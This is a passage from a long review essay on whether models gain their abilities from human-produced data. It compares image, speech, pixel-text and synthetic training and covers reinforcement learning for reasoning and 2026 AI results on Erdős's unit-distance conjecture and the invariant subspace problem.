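Fan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by keeping only the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents. An image-only model trained on these scored 40.4% on reading text and charts, compared with 26.8% for the same model trained on the whole collection and 36.1% for a caption-trained model. A chart shows something that a person has already measured, sorted and labelled, so the image-only model outperformed the caption-trained one on this skill partly because its images already contained human work.

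Most photographs are less thoroughly digested than a chart, but a photographer usually puts the subject near the middle, in focus and in good light, which helps separate a cup from its table. Nobody knows how much image-only training depends on this. Models trained on ImageNet did not improve with size, but this shows only that they need a larger and more varied collection, because people chose those pictures too. Fan and colleagues leave uncurated images to future work. Training the same models on 2 billion frames from security cameras would be a good test.

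### Single letters and blank pictures

The digestion view predicts that text should help vision more than vision helps text, and results from most of these experiments support this. But the four Meta studies share several researchers, so they are not fully independent. The group outside Meta, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, found the clearest benefit from vision to text.

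Another result from *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* makes the asymmetry harder to interpret. Training on lines in which every "word" was a single letter repeated a few times lowered image loss more than training on real web text did. Similarly, pictures of one flat colour lowered text perplexity by 0.211, although photographs had raised it. Repeated letters contain no human thought, so at least part of text's effect on image loss doesn't depend on human thought.

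The effect also depended on the network's design. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The letters and blank pictures helped when text and images shared the attention step but had separate feed-forward steps. When text and images shared everything, the same data made the model worse at both. This fits the parity view, since engineers can change how a network divides its work.

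But image loss mostly reflects how well a model reproduces shapes and textures, and the researchers did not test whether repeated letters also improve answers to questions about pictures. Meaning is more likely to matter for those questions. When Han and colleagues varied the content of the text but kept the amount fixed, the answers changed. A direct test would repeat the first experiment with 200 billion tokens of repeated letters in place of web text. If the models answered questions about pictures just as well, that would be strong evidence for the parity view. If only the image loss improved, the digestion view would remain plausible, but its supporters would still have to show that code helps because people reasoned when they wrote it, not because it follows strict rules.

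## Whether the advantage lies in human content or in the symbolic format

It is unclear why computer code helps, and the same uncertainty applies to most text, because it is both composed by people and written in a compact notation that spells a word the same way every time. To find out which property matters, researchers need data that have only one of them.

| | Symbolic | Not symbolic |
|---|---|---|
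| People produced it | Text | Speech |
| People did not produce it | Genomes, sequences generated by rules | Natural video |

"Symbolic" here means built from a small, fixed set of signs, with the same thing always written the same way. If text's advantage comes from its human content, speech should be nearly as good for training and genomes should be poor, whereas if it comes from the format, genomes should be good and speech poor. Pictures of printed words provide another test, because they change only the form in which a model receives the content.

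### What speech adds to the words

The first thorough comparison of speech and text, *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), gave discouraging results for speech. Cuervo and Marxer trained more than 50 models on recordings alone, with 20 million to 823 million parameters, and compared them with Pythia, a family of text models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They converted each second of sound into 25 tokens, drawn from a set of 500 possible codes. The main test was whether a model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical version of it.

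Scores rose roughly as Q ∝ C^γ, where Q is the score and C is the computing power used in training. The exponent γ was 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech. Ten times as much computing power therefore multiplies a text model's score by 10^0.066, or 1.16. To make the same gain, a speech model needs its computing power to grow by a factor k:

k^0.021 = 10^0.066

k = 10^(0.066/0.021) = 10^3.14 ≈ 1,400

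The factor depends on the size of the increase in computing power and on the test. Doubling the computing power for text corresponds to about a ninefold increase for speech. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold increase for text corresponds to about a 500-fold increase for speech when the test is choosing the sensible ending of a short story, but only a 36-fold increase when the test is rejecting an ending taken from a different story.

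Cuervo and Marxer thought their forecasts for speech were optimistic, partly because the forecasts did not account for scores levelling off near the top. Their best speech model scored 61.3% on grammar, compared with 80.0% for the largest Pythia model and 50% for guessing.

In *Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find which feature of speech causes this failure. They converted the same 50,000 hours of recordings into several formats, each closer to sound than the last, and trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on each. The last column below gives the perplexity that a separate language model assigned to these models' continuations, where lower means more plausible.

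| Form of the training data | Tokens per second | Telling real words from invented ones | Grammar | Story endings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in word pieces | 4.5 | 85.1% | 74.9% | 73.6% | 51 |
| Text in single letters | 14.5 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 66.0% | 55 |
| Speech sounds, one token each | 10 | 85.8% | 74.5% | 66.6% | 69 |
| Speech sounds, repeated for as long as they last | 50 | 85.5% | 66.2% | 58.3% | 130 |
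| Codes computed from the audio | 50 | 50.8% | 57.3% | 52.9% | 313 |

Replacing letters with speech sounds made little difference to the three accuracy scores. Stretching the sounds to their real length lowered the scores for both grammar and story endings by about eight points. The final step added accent, intonation and other variation in voice and delivery, after which the model could no longer recognise a real word. Wang and colleagues conclude that this variation does the most damage, followed by length. On story endings, however, length lowered the score more, although the score had little room left to fall by the last step.

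The last two rows of the table both use tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which is further evidence that discreteness is not enough. The word "cup" has one spelling no matter who says it, while the audio codes for it change with every speaker and sentence. That regularity is partly a human achievement, because a writing system leaves out the speaker's voice and groups many different sounds under one word, much as the witness to the falling cup grouped patches of colour into an object. Both columns of the comparison therefore depend on human work more than they appear to.

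The size of the penalty also depends on the setup. Cuervo and Marxer's best speech model scored 78.0% on the same kind of story test, far above the 52.9% in the table. It used half as many tokens per second, and its training data included synthetic short stories read aloud by a computer. But shorter sequences don't always help. When Cuervo and Marxer shortened them by about 40% by merging common runs of codes, their models did worse on the language tests.

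### The same sentences, spoken and written

Most speech models and text models have learned from different material, so a difference in their abilities could come from the subject matter. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) avoided this problem in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*. In one experiment, they used a speech synthesiser to turn about 2 million sentences from web pages into recordings, then trained one model on the text, one on the recordings, and one on both. The third model generated text slightly ahead of the matching speech.

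The researchers then gave each model the opening of an utterance from the same collection, transcribed any speech it produced, and had a separate language model judge the continuation. Perplexity was about 31 for the text model, 48 for the speech-and-text model, and 230 for the speech-only model. The two speech models scored nearly the same on local patterns of speech sounds, so the speech-only model had learned how English sounds but not how to say much that made sense.

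All three models started from a model already trained on text, which makes the result hard to interpret. The speech-only model performed badly despite this earlier training on written English, but the starting point may also have favoured the models that kept using text.

Scale can make up for much of the difference. On another dataset, the small speech-only model had a perplexity of 182 and the small speech-and-text model 53. A published speech-only model with about 16 times as many parameters and 24 times as much audio also scored 53. This larger model too had started from a text model, but its score is still decent evidence for the parity view's prediction that enough data and computing power will overcome an awkward format.

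Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, had already challenged the bleak forecast from 2024. They trained existing text models further on sequences that switch between speech and writing, sometimes in mid-sentence. These models improved much faster with added computing power than Cuervo and Marxer's speech-only models. At the largest budget, the best one had 7 billion parameters and trained on 4.2 billion tokens, whereas the speech-only scaling law would have put the optimum at 463 million parameters and 72 billion tokens.

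Maimon and colleagues show that a model can learn something from writing and use it in speech. It needs relatively little audio because it has already learned most of the content from text. They don't count the computing power used to train the original text models, so they don't show that learning from speech takes little computing power overall.

### Printed words as pictures

*Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) describes PIXEL, a model that learned English from pictures of text, so its input was pixels rather than letters or tokens. The researchers drew text on a strip 16 pixels high, cut the strip into squares, hid a quarter of them, and trained the network to redraw the missing squares. The text was nearly the same as that used for BERT, an earlier model that learned by filling in missing words.

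On a standard collection of English tests, PIXEL averaged 74.1 and BERT 80.0, although PIXEL was somewhat smaller. Most of what BERT had gained from the text was still gained when the text was presented as images. The gap was larger on judging whether sentences are grammatical, where PIXEL scored 38.4 and BERT 60.3 (0 is chance and 100 is perfect). PIXEL did better with unfamiliar scripts. After training on labelled examples in Coptic, it identified the parts of speech of 96.0% of words and BERT only 26.5%, because nearly all the Coptic words were missing from BERT's vocabulary.

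In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) provide a way to separate format from content. They trained both networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, starting from either random parameters or the usual pretrained ones.

| Starting point | BERT | PIXEL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 78.8% | 54.0% | 24.8 points |
| Pretrained on English | 92.3% | 85.9% | 6.4 points |

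With no pretraining, the tokenised format was a large advantage, because a network that receives "dreadful" as one or two tokens can quickly link it to bad reviews, while PIXEL first had to learn that certain marks form a word. Pretraining removed about three-quarters of this advantage.

However, PIXEL's knowledge was harder to use. When Tang and colleagues froze the pretrained networks and trained only a simple classifier on top, BERT scored 86.1% and PIXEL 66.7%. In another task, PIXEL succeeded in nine out of ten runs, but in none after a small change to a training setting, while BERT succeeded every time. PIXEL lost much less accuracy than BERT when the text contained typos, which change only a few pixels but can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

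PIXEL fills in gaps anywhere in a strip of rendered text. *Autoregressive Pre-Training on Pixels and Texts* (2024) introduced PixelGPT, which is closer to an ordinary language model because it predicts the next piece of rendered text from the pieces before it.

*DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes a system that shortens text by turning a page into image tokens, from which a language model writes the page out again. It recovered about 97% of the text with up to ten text tokens for every image token, and about 60% at a ratio of 20 to 1. An image token can carry more information than a text token because it is a list of numbers rather than an entry in a vocabulary.

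But the image tokens did not contain all of the text that the system produced. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, scrambled sentences and words so that they no longer made sense, and accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%. The language model had been using patterns learned from human writing to fill in text that was missing from the image tokens. Because the model already knew the language, DeepSeek-OCR's ability to reconstruct text from a blurred copy is weaker evidence than PIXEL that a network can learn language from pictures.

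### Brackets, cellular automata and piano music

If the advantage comes from the format, symbol sequences with no human author should also make good training data. Several teams have tested this by training a model on such sequences before training it on text.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) briefly trained language models on strings of brackets before training them on text. Every opening bracket must be closed, but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". Sentences have similar long-distance links, such as the one between "cup" and "broke" in "the cup that the cat knocked over broke". A model with a billion parameters that started on brackets reached the same loss on text with 33% fewer tokens in total than one trained only on text. Starting on random strings made the later training on text worse, so practice at predicting symbols was not enough.

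In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) proposed that text is useful for its structure, not its meaning. They used cellular automata, a kind of rule-generated data in which Finzi and colleagues had found learnable structure, but they kept the grids small and gave each one a new random rule. A model could predict a grid's history well only by inferring its rule along the way. Training first on 164 million tokens of this data lowered perplexity on text by about 4 to 6% in models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters, and it worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

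Seven months later, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, traced much of this gain to the scale of the random numbers with which the token vectors start. They repeated one of the experiments and got a 5.4% improvement. When they changed the scale, the model that had trained only on text improved by 9.0%, and the benefit of the automata disappeared.

They also tested whether artificial data are worth the computing power they use. When every model had the same total computing power, no artificial first stage gave a lower loss than training only on text. This held even with only 100 million tokens of text, which the models had to go over repeatedly. When the first stage was added on top of the text training, brackets and automata did help models with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit had gone by 1 billion, far fewer than the trillions that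 commercial models train on.

The models also lost their skill at the artificial sequences soon after training switched to text. Stern and colleagues' largest model had 881 million parameters, while Lee and colleagues reported gains at up to 3 billion. A benefit at larger sizes therefore remains possible, though it would be strange for it to be absent at 881 million parameters and present at 3 billion.

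Veitsman, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, compared a wider range of first training stages on small models that later learned English, Dutch and Chinese. Piano music, artificial grammars and the simpler automata helped most. With the best of these, a model could match the loss of text-only training with about 60% as many tokens. Protein sequences helped a little. Random numbers also helped a little, which contradicts Hu and colleagues. None of these reliably improved scores on language tests. A first stage of English Wikipedia lowered the loss far more than anything else.

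Piano music is composed by people and can be written as symbols, but it makes no statements about the world. It helped about as much as the grammars did, which suggests that a human author adds little if the data don't describe anything. However, the grammars also had some human influence, since their rules came from a collection of analysed English sentences.

In all of these experiments, the models still had to train on text afterwards. If a model trained only on rule-made sequences had anything like the breadth of a language model, that would show that the format is sufficient, but no team has produced one.

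### Learning from examples in a genome model

Many researchers have attributed in-context learning, the ability to learn a new task from examples in a prompt, to special features of human language. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) looks for this ability in Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of DNA.

One experiment tested Evo2 and Qwen3, a family of text models, on 100 rules for changing one string of eight zeros and ones into another, such as reversing the order or flipping every digit. The zeros and ones were replaced with letters of DNA for Evo2 and with two other digits chosen at random for Qwen3. The largest models in each family had been trained with roughly similar computing power. After 128 examples of a rule, the largest Evo2 applied it correctly to a new string more than 40% of the time, and the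 largest Qwen3 about 35%. Both did better than a program that always gave the most common answer among the examples.

So in-context learning can arise from data that no human wrote. Genomes contain many repeated and slightly altered stretches of DNA, which a model can predict better if it uses what came earlier in the sequence. But unlike raw recordings, genomes have been filtered over a long history. Natural selection kept the sequences that worked, as culture has filtered language, though with no mind involved.

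Breslow and colleagues warn against concluding that Evo2 is the better learner. Long runs of a few repeated characters are normal in DNA and rare in text. Qwen3 copied a string unchanged only 12.5% of the time in this format, though it does the same task easily when the examples have arrows and line breaks. Its scores also jumped when the researchers used actual zeros and ones, which appear in its training text. The experiment shows that one important ability can arise without human content, but whether a genome model could acquire many of the others remains open.

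### What each factor accounts for

The advantage of a symbolic format comes from at least three properties, which are consistency, length and discreteness. Consistency matters most, at least for recognising words, and length comes next. Discreteness seems to matter least, since PIXEL kept most of BERT's ability without it, while Wang and colleagues' audio codes were discrete and barely worked. PIXEL still had consistency, because a printed word looks much the same each time. Together, the three properties explain most of text's lead over speech. In Wang and colleagues' grammar test, changing the format of the same recordings removed about 70% of the text model's margin over guessing.

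Text's advantage over other symbolic data comes mostly from its human content. For the same amount of training, no program-generated data was better than more text, and adding such data helped less as the amount of text grew. This fits the view that text is pre-digested human thought but doesn't show that it is correct, since text could also be better because of the facts it contains or because the tests are in language.

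The advantage can't be divided into separate percentages for human content and symbolic format, because the contribution of each depends on the other. Speech contains human knowledge that a model can extract only with a great deal of computing power, while a string of brackets takes little computing power to learn from but contains no knowledge of the world. Content seems to determine what a model can eventually learn, and format seems to determine how much computing power the learning takes.

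Natural video has the weakest evidence of the four cells, because the video models described so far learned mostly from footage that people had chosen and often labelled. Breslow and colleagues know of only one claim of in-context learning from pictures, by Bai and colleagues, and they discount it because the prompts were runs of consecutive frames, which a model can continue without inferring any rule. That objection doesn't apply to Bai and colleagues' prompts with depth maps, though people had annotated some of the training pictures.

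The evidence for genomes is also thin, because it comes from one family of models and mostly from one kind of puzzle. But that puzzle would be easy to draw as a row of eight black and white squares, so researchers could train a large model on uncaptioned footage from fixed cameras and show it the same 100 rules in picture form.

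## Whether language models reason because people wrote their reasoning down

Unlike genomes or strings of brackets, textbooks, forum answers and published proofs show people working through problems in steps. The exposure claim, the boldest part of the digestion view, is that models learned to reason from such passages. Language models now commonly write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these often look like a person's working, but the resemblance doesn't show that a model needs human examples to learn to reason.

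### Facts that never appear together

Writing out steps helps a language model, which is odd because the steps give it no new information about the world. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) traces the benefit to training data that come in small clusters of related facts. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages do both. A model asked about the climate of France's capital can connect the two facts by first writing "Paris".

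Suppose that some documents describe cups on tilted tables and others describe cups that fall. Let A mean that the table is tilted, B that the cup slides off, and C that the cup breaks. From the first documents a model learns that P(B|A) = 0.9, and from the second that P(C|B) = 0.8 and P(C|not B) = 0.1. If the tilt affects the chance of a breakage only through whether the cup slides off, then

P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + P(not B|A) × P(C|not B)

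= 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

The model can reach this figure even though A and C never appeared together in its training data. Without the middle step, it could do little better than give the overall frequency of broken cups. If 30% of all cups slide off, that frequency is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, less than half the right answer.

Prystawski and colleagues proved a general version of this for an idealized learner whose training data show only neighbouring pairs of variables in a chain. For any two variables that aren't neighbours, going through the variables in between gives a less biased estimate than answering directly.

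They also tested the idea on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1, some of which influenced others. The researchers trained a small network on a million samples from each world. Each sample listed the values of variables from one neighbourhood, in random order, with lines such as "X42=1". Some pairs of related variables never appeared in the same sample, and the researchers tested how well the networks could estimate one variable in such a pair from the other. The networks were much more accurate when they first generated values for other variables. This benefit almost disappeared when each sample covered nearly the whole world, and it depended on the neighbourhoods grouping variables that influenced each other.

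Intermediate steps also reduced the amount of training data needed. A network trained on local samples with intermediate steps became accurate after about 120 million tokens. A network trained on complete samples, with no pairs held back, needed more than three times as much training to do as well when answering directly.

This counts against the exposure claim, because the networks produced useful intermediate steps without any reasoning to copy. A program had generated the lists at random, and no sample contained a worked solution. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that data generated by simple algorithms can improve particular kinds of algorithmic reasoning.

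Human writers may still supply the grouping that made the neighbourhoods useful, since people tend to write about related things together. Text would then help because of what writers select, rather than because it shows their reasoning. A camera also records things that are close together in space and time, and Prystawski and colleagues based their idea partly on the limits of first-person experience. By their account, video should support stepwise reasoning too, provided the model has a compact way to write down the intermediate steps.

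Solving real problems takes more than combining known probabilities. A mathematician has to choose among countless possible steps, often using abstract principles, which the artificial worlds lacked.

### Which documents help a model do sums

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) traced real models' answers back to training documents. Measuring a document's influence exactly means removing it, retraining the model and seeing how the answer changes, which would take far too much computation for millions of documents. The researchers instead used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if training had given one document slightly more weight.

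The study used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million passages from their pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were easy: two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving simple equations.

If a model answers by retrieval, passages that contain the answer should rank among the most influential. The researchers found the answer in the 500 most influential passages for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger one's. For reasoning questions, they found it only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. A lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain this difference, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the sample contained answers to individual steps in passages that ranked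 below the top 500.

The passages that most influenced the models' reasoning often showed a method. The 100 most influential passages included an explanation of how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that works out the line through two points. Passages that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers.

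These results are good evidence that models learn procedures from what people wrote, but weaker evidence that they learn from written-out thinking, because a formula in a computer program is a finished method that doesn't show how anyone discovered it. Code was also over-represented among the passages that most reduced the probability of the models' answers, so it did not always help.

The sample covered only a small part of the pretraining data, so the rest could contain highly influential passages with the exact answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple sums. They did not trace the influence of later training.

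### Why one model improved and another did not

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, went further by changing the text and observing the effect. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

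The team trained two 3-billion-parameter language models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.2, on the game with the same kind of reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before the training began, especially checking and backtracking. This difference matters because reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so it can strengthen a habit only if some of them already contain it.

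Next, the team gave Llama a small set of worked examples with these habits before the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. Meaningless filler of the same length left it at about 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone did not explain the benefit. Examples that reached the wrong answer worked as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the habits. This fits Karpathy's suspicion that a document's facts can matter less than how its author thought.

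People seldom write down their checks and false starts. Gandhi and colleagues found few examples of either in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text. They selected documents that did contain them and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of text based on these documents. After reinforcement learning, this version of Llama did about as well as Qwen, while a version trained on documents without checks or false starts improved little.

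This experiment comes closer than the others on exposure to showing cause and effect, but AI models wrote or rewrote all its examples. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the Countdown solutions, and a larger Qwen model turned the web pages into questions, thoughts and answers, which may have made the reasoning clearer than it was in the original pages. The study also covers only one game and two small models.

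The habits also lost their human form during training. Early on, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment until it found the solution.

### The thinking that writers leave out

If most writers leave out their false starts, a model trained on their text gets the results of their thinking but little of the process. People who see text as pre-digested thought usually count this compression as an advantage, but Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat it as a handicap in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. A person reading a research paper fills in missing steps and background, and the researchers wanted a model to do the same.

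Researchers split mathematical web pages into short passages and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write the thoughts that might have led to each one. They then continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the passages and thoughts together. For comparison, they trained separate copies on the original pages alone, on a much larger set of pages, and on paraphrases in which GPT-4o-mini had included the reasoning. They trained every copy for 8 billion tokens.

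| Training text | Competition mathematics | School word problems |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of web pages, no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning included | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| 480 million tokens of web pages with reconstructed thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

This result supports the exposure claim, because adding the working to 480 million tokens of text helped more than replacing that text with nearly 17 times as many distinct tokens.

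But GPT-4o-mini wrote these thoughts, not the original writers. It was far more capable than TinyLlama, so some of the gain must have come from its knowledge. It also wrote the paraphrases, which worked less well, so its greater capability can't explain the whole result.

Ruan and colleagues reduced this dependence in a second experiment. After a short period of training on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, TinyLlama generated its own for a new collection of text. It produced four candidate thoughts for each passage, and the researchers' program chose one at random in proportion to a weight:

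w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

X is the passage and Z is the thought. The numerator is high when the thought is plausible in itself and makes the passage easy to predict. The denominator lowers the weight of thoughts that the model would readily produce for that passage. The team trained a new model on the chosen thoughts, used it to generate better ones, and repeated the process. Scores on competition mathematics rose for at least three rounds.

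So a model can recover useful reasoning from finished text once it has a few examples to start from. This supports the digestion view by suggesting that an author's reasoning leaves recoverable traces in the conclusions, but it weakens the claim that the reasoning has to be written down. Nobody knows whether the reconstructed thoughts resemble what the authors thought. If Fedorenko and her co-authors are right that thinking doesn't take place in words, the two may have little in common.

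### Reasoning learned from reward

AlphaZero became stronger than any person at chess and Go through self-play, and it is the best-known evidence that a machine can find deep strategies without human examples. But its designers gave it the exact rules, a clear result at the end of every game and a procedure for searching ahead.

The Chinese company DeepSeek brought language models closer to this approach in 2025 with its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions. Researchers call this the "zero" setting. A program rewarded correct final answers, and the model began to write longer reasoning with more searching and checking.

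The "zero" in the name refers only to what happens after pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* why starting from nothing, as AlphaZero did, would be nearly impossible with language. A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰ different ten-token answers, and almost all are gibberish that would never earn a reward. Karpathy's early web agent had the same problem. Pretraining on text solves this problem but may also limit the model, because it seldom tries anything very different from what it learned in pretraining.

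### Adding ability or selecting it

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new reasoning abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Many measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance on each attempt therefore has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

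Yue and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on difficult mathematics, then tested it on 821 new problems. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In another test, on 30 exam problems, the original model solved 23 within the attempts allowed, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved only 19, all among those 23. The researchers concluded that the training had selected good reasoning from what the original model could already produce.

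A high pass@k can include some luck. For the hardest problems, Yue and colleagues checked the working by hand and usually found at least one sound solution. But one of the two solutions they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the answer is right. The same solution also abandons two failed approaches, so the Qwen model was backtracking before any reinforcement learning.

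Several studies support the selection side. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that the training changed which answers models gave without reshaping how they internally represented arithmetic errors. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning can't do much more than this unless something outside the model supplies new solutions for it to learn from.

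Other studies have found that models gain new ability during training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a falling average can hide this gain, because too much training on easy problems lowers pass@256 even if the model has also learned to solve harder ones. In its experiments, some problems that the starting model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training. When training used only problems that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting level.

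The order of training seems to matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning improved only reliability in models that had already trained on correct solutions to the same questions. When it started straight from a pretraining checkpoint, it also raised pass@32, the share of questions a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. This doesn't fully answer Yue and colleagues, who also started from pretrained models in their mathematics experiments. Their original models sometimes overtook the trained ones only after hundreds of attempts.

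Another possibility is that reinforcement learning combines skills the model already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, f and g, but not their combination, f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn to combine them. The paper also describes work by Qin and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning mostly helped models carry out methods they already knew, while poor planning still limited them on unfamiliar problems.

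*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) suggests that a few token choices may account for much of the difference between a pretrained model and one trained by reinforcement learning. Its researchers replaced a small share of the tokens in the pretrained model's text with those the reinforcement-trained model would have chosen. The combination solved more problems within 256 attempts than the reinforcement-trained model did. Making the pretrained model favour its most probable answers did not consistently produce the same gain as reinforcement learning.

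Part of the disagreement is about what it means to have an ability. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a pretrained model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so no realistic number of attempts would be enough. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 99% per step, the model completes the proof 37% of the time. The training has only selected steps the model could already take, but the ability to finish the proof is new in practice. Tests with a few hundred attempts at exam problems are poorly suited to detecting this kind of gain.

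Both sides start with models already trained on text. Their experiments show how much reinforcement learning can add to that training, but none shows a model learning to reason in language through reward alone.

### Beyond what people knew

Yudkowsky argued that even if models inherit their reasoning from people, imitation doesn't limit them to what people know. In 2026, AI systems settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

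In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, the exponent falls slowly towards 1, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, doubling the number of points multiplies the number of pairs by about 2.02.

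Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, verified the proof and wrote a shorter, more general version. Specialists in algebraic number theory had known its main tools for decades. Erdős's grid can be described using the Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems, keeping the scale fixed and moving to a richer system each time. Sawin explains in The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* that the obvious approach, taking larger and larger pieces of one such system, only leads back to Erdős's result.

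The model took its tools from human mathematics but combined them in a way nobody had published. It also went against the prevailing opinion that Erdős was right. A system that only reproduced what mathematicians believed would have been unlikely to look for a disproof. Thomas Bloom, who helped check the proof, said a person would have needed four things: a lot of time for the problem, a willingness to bet against Erdős, the idea of generalizing his construction to other number systems, and a good knowledge of a specialized branch of number theory. He credits the AI with "superhuman levels of patience" and wide knowledge.

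That explanation fits the digestion view, because it attributes the discovery to broad inherited knowledge and a lot of searching. Timothy Gowers, another of the mathematicians, was relieved to learn that the result was a disproof, because patience and trial and error could more easily explain a disproof than a proof. But he expected AI to soon produce solutions that mathematicians would "find hard to explain away".

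Ideas have since also passed from machines to people. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues used similar techniques on another of Erdős's problems, which led to the paper *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026). Future models will train on papers in which people have explained and extended a machine's idea.

In December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, describes as one of the oldest problems in mathematics. An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space in which lengths and angles make sense, must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by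 constructing an operator with no such subspace. Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt the formal version of the proof in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, and it passed three separate proof-checking programs. Mathematicians had already found operators like this on some Banach spaces, a broader class, so here too the model had earlier human work to build on.

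These results refute the idea that training on human text limits a model to what people already know, at least in mathematics. They don't show how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power spent on the search each contributed. OpenAI says its model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics. It measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing power, but did not report results for different training text. As Smithsonian Magazine notes, the company released a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original, so outsiders can't see in detail how the model arrived at the idea.

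Researchers could test how much the model depended on existing number theory by removing the relevant work from the training text and repeating everything else. If the new model still found the construction, existing mathematical tools would matter less than Bloom's account suggests.

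## Scientific papers or raw measurements as training data for AI in science

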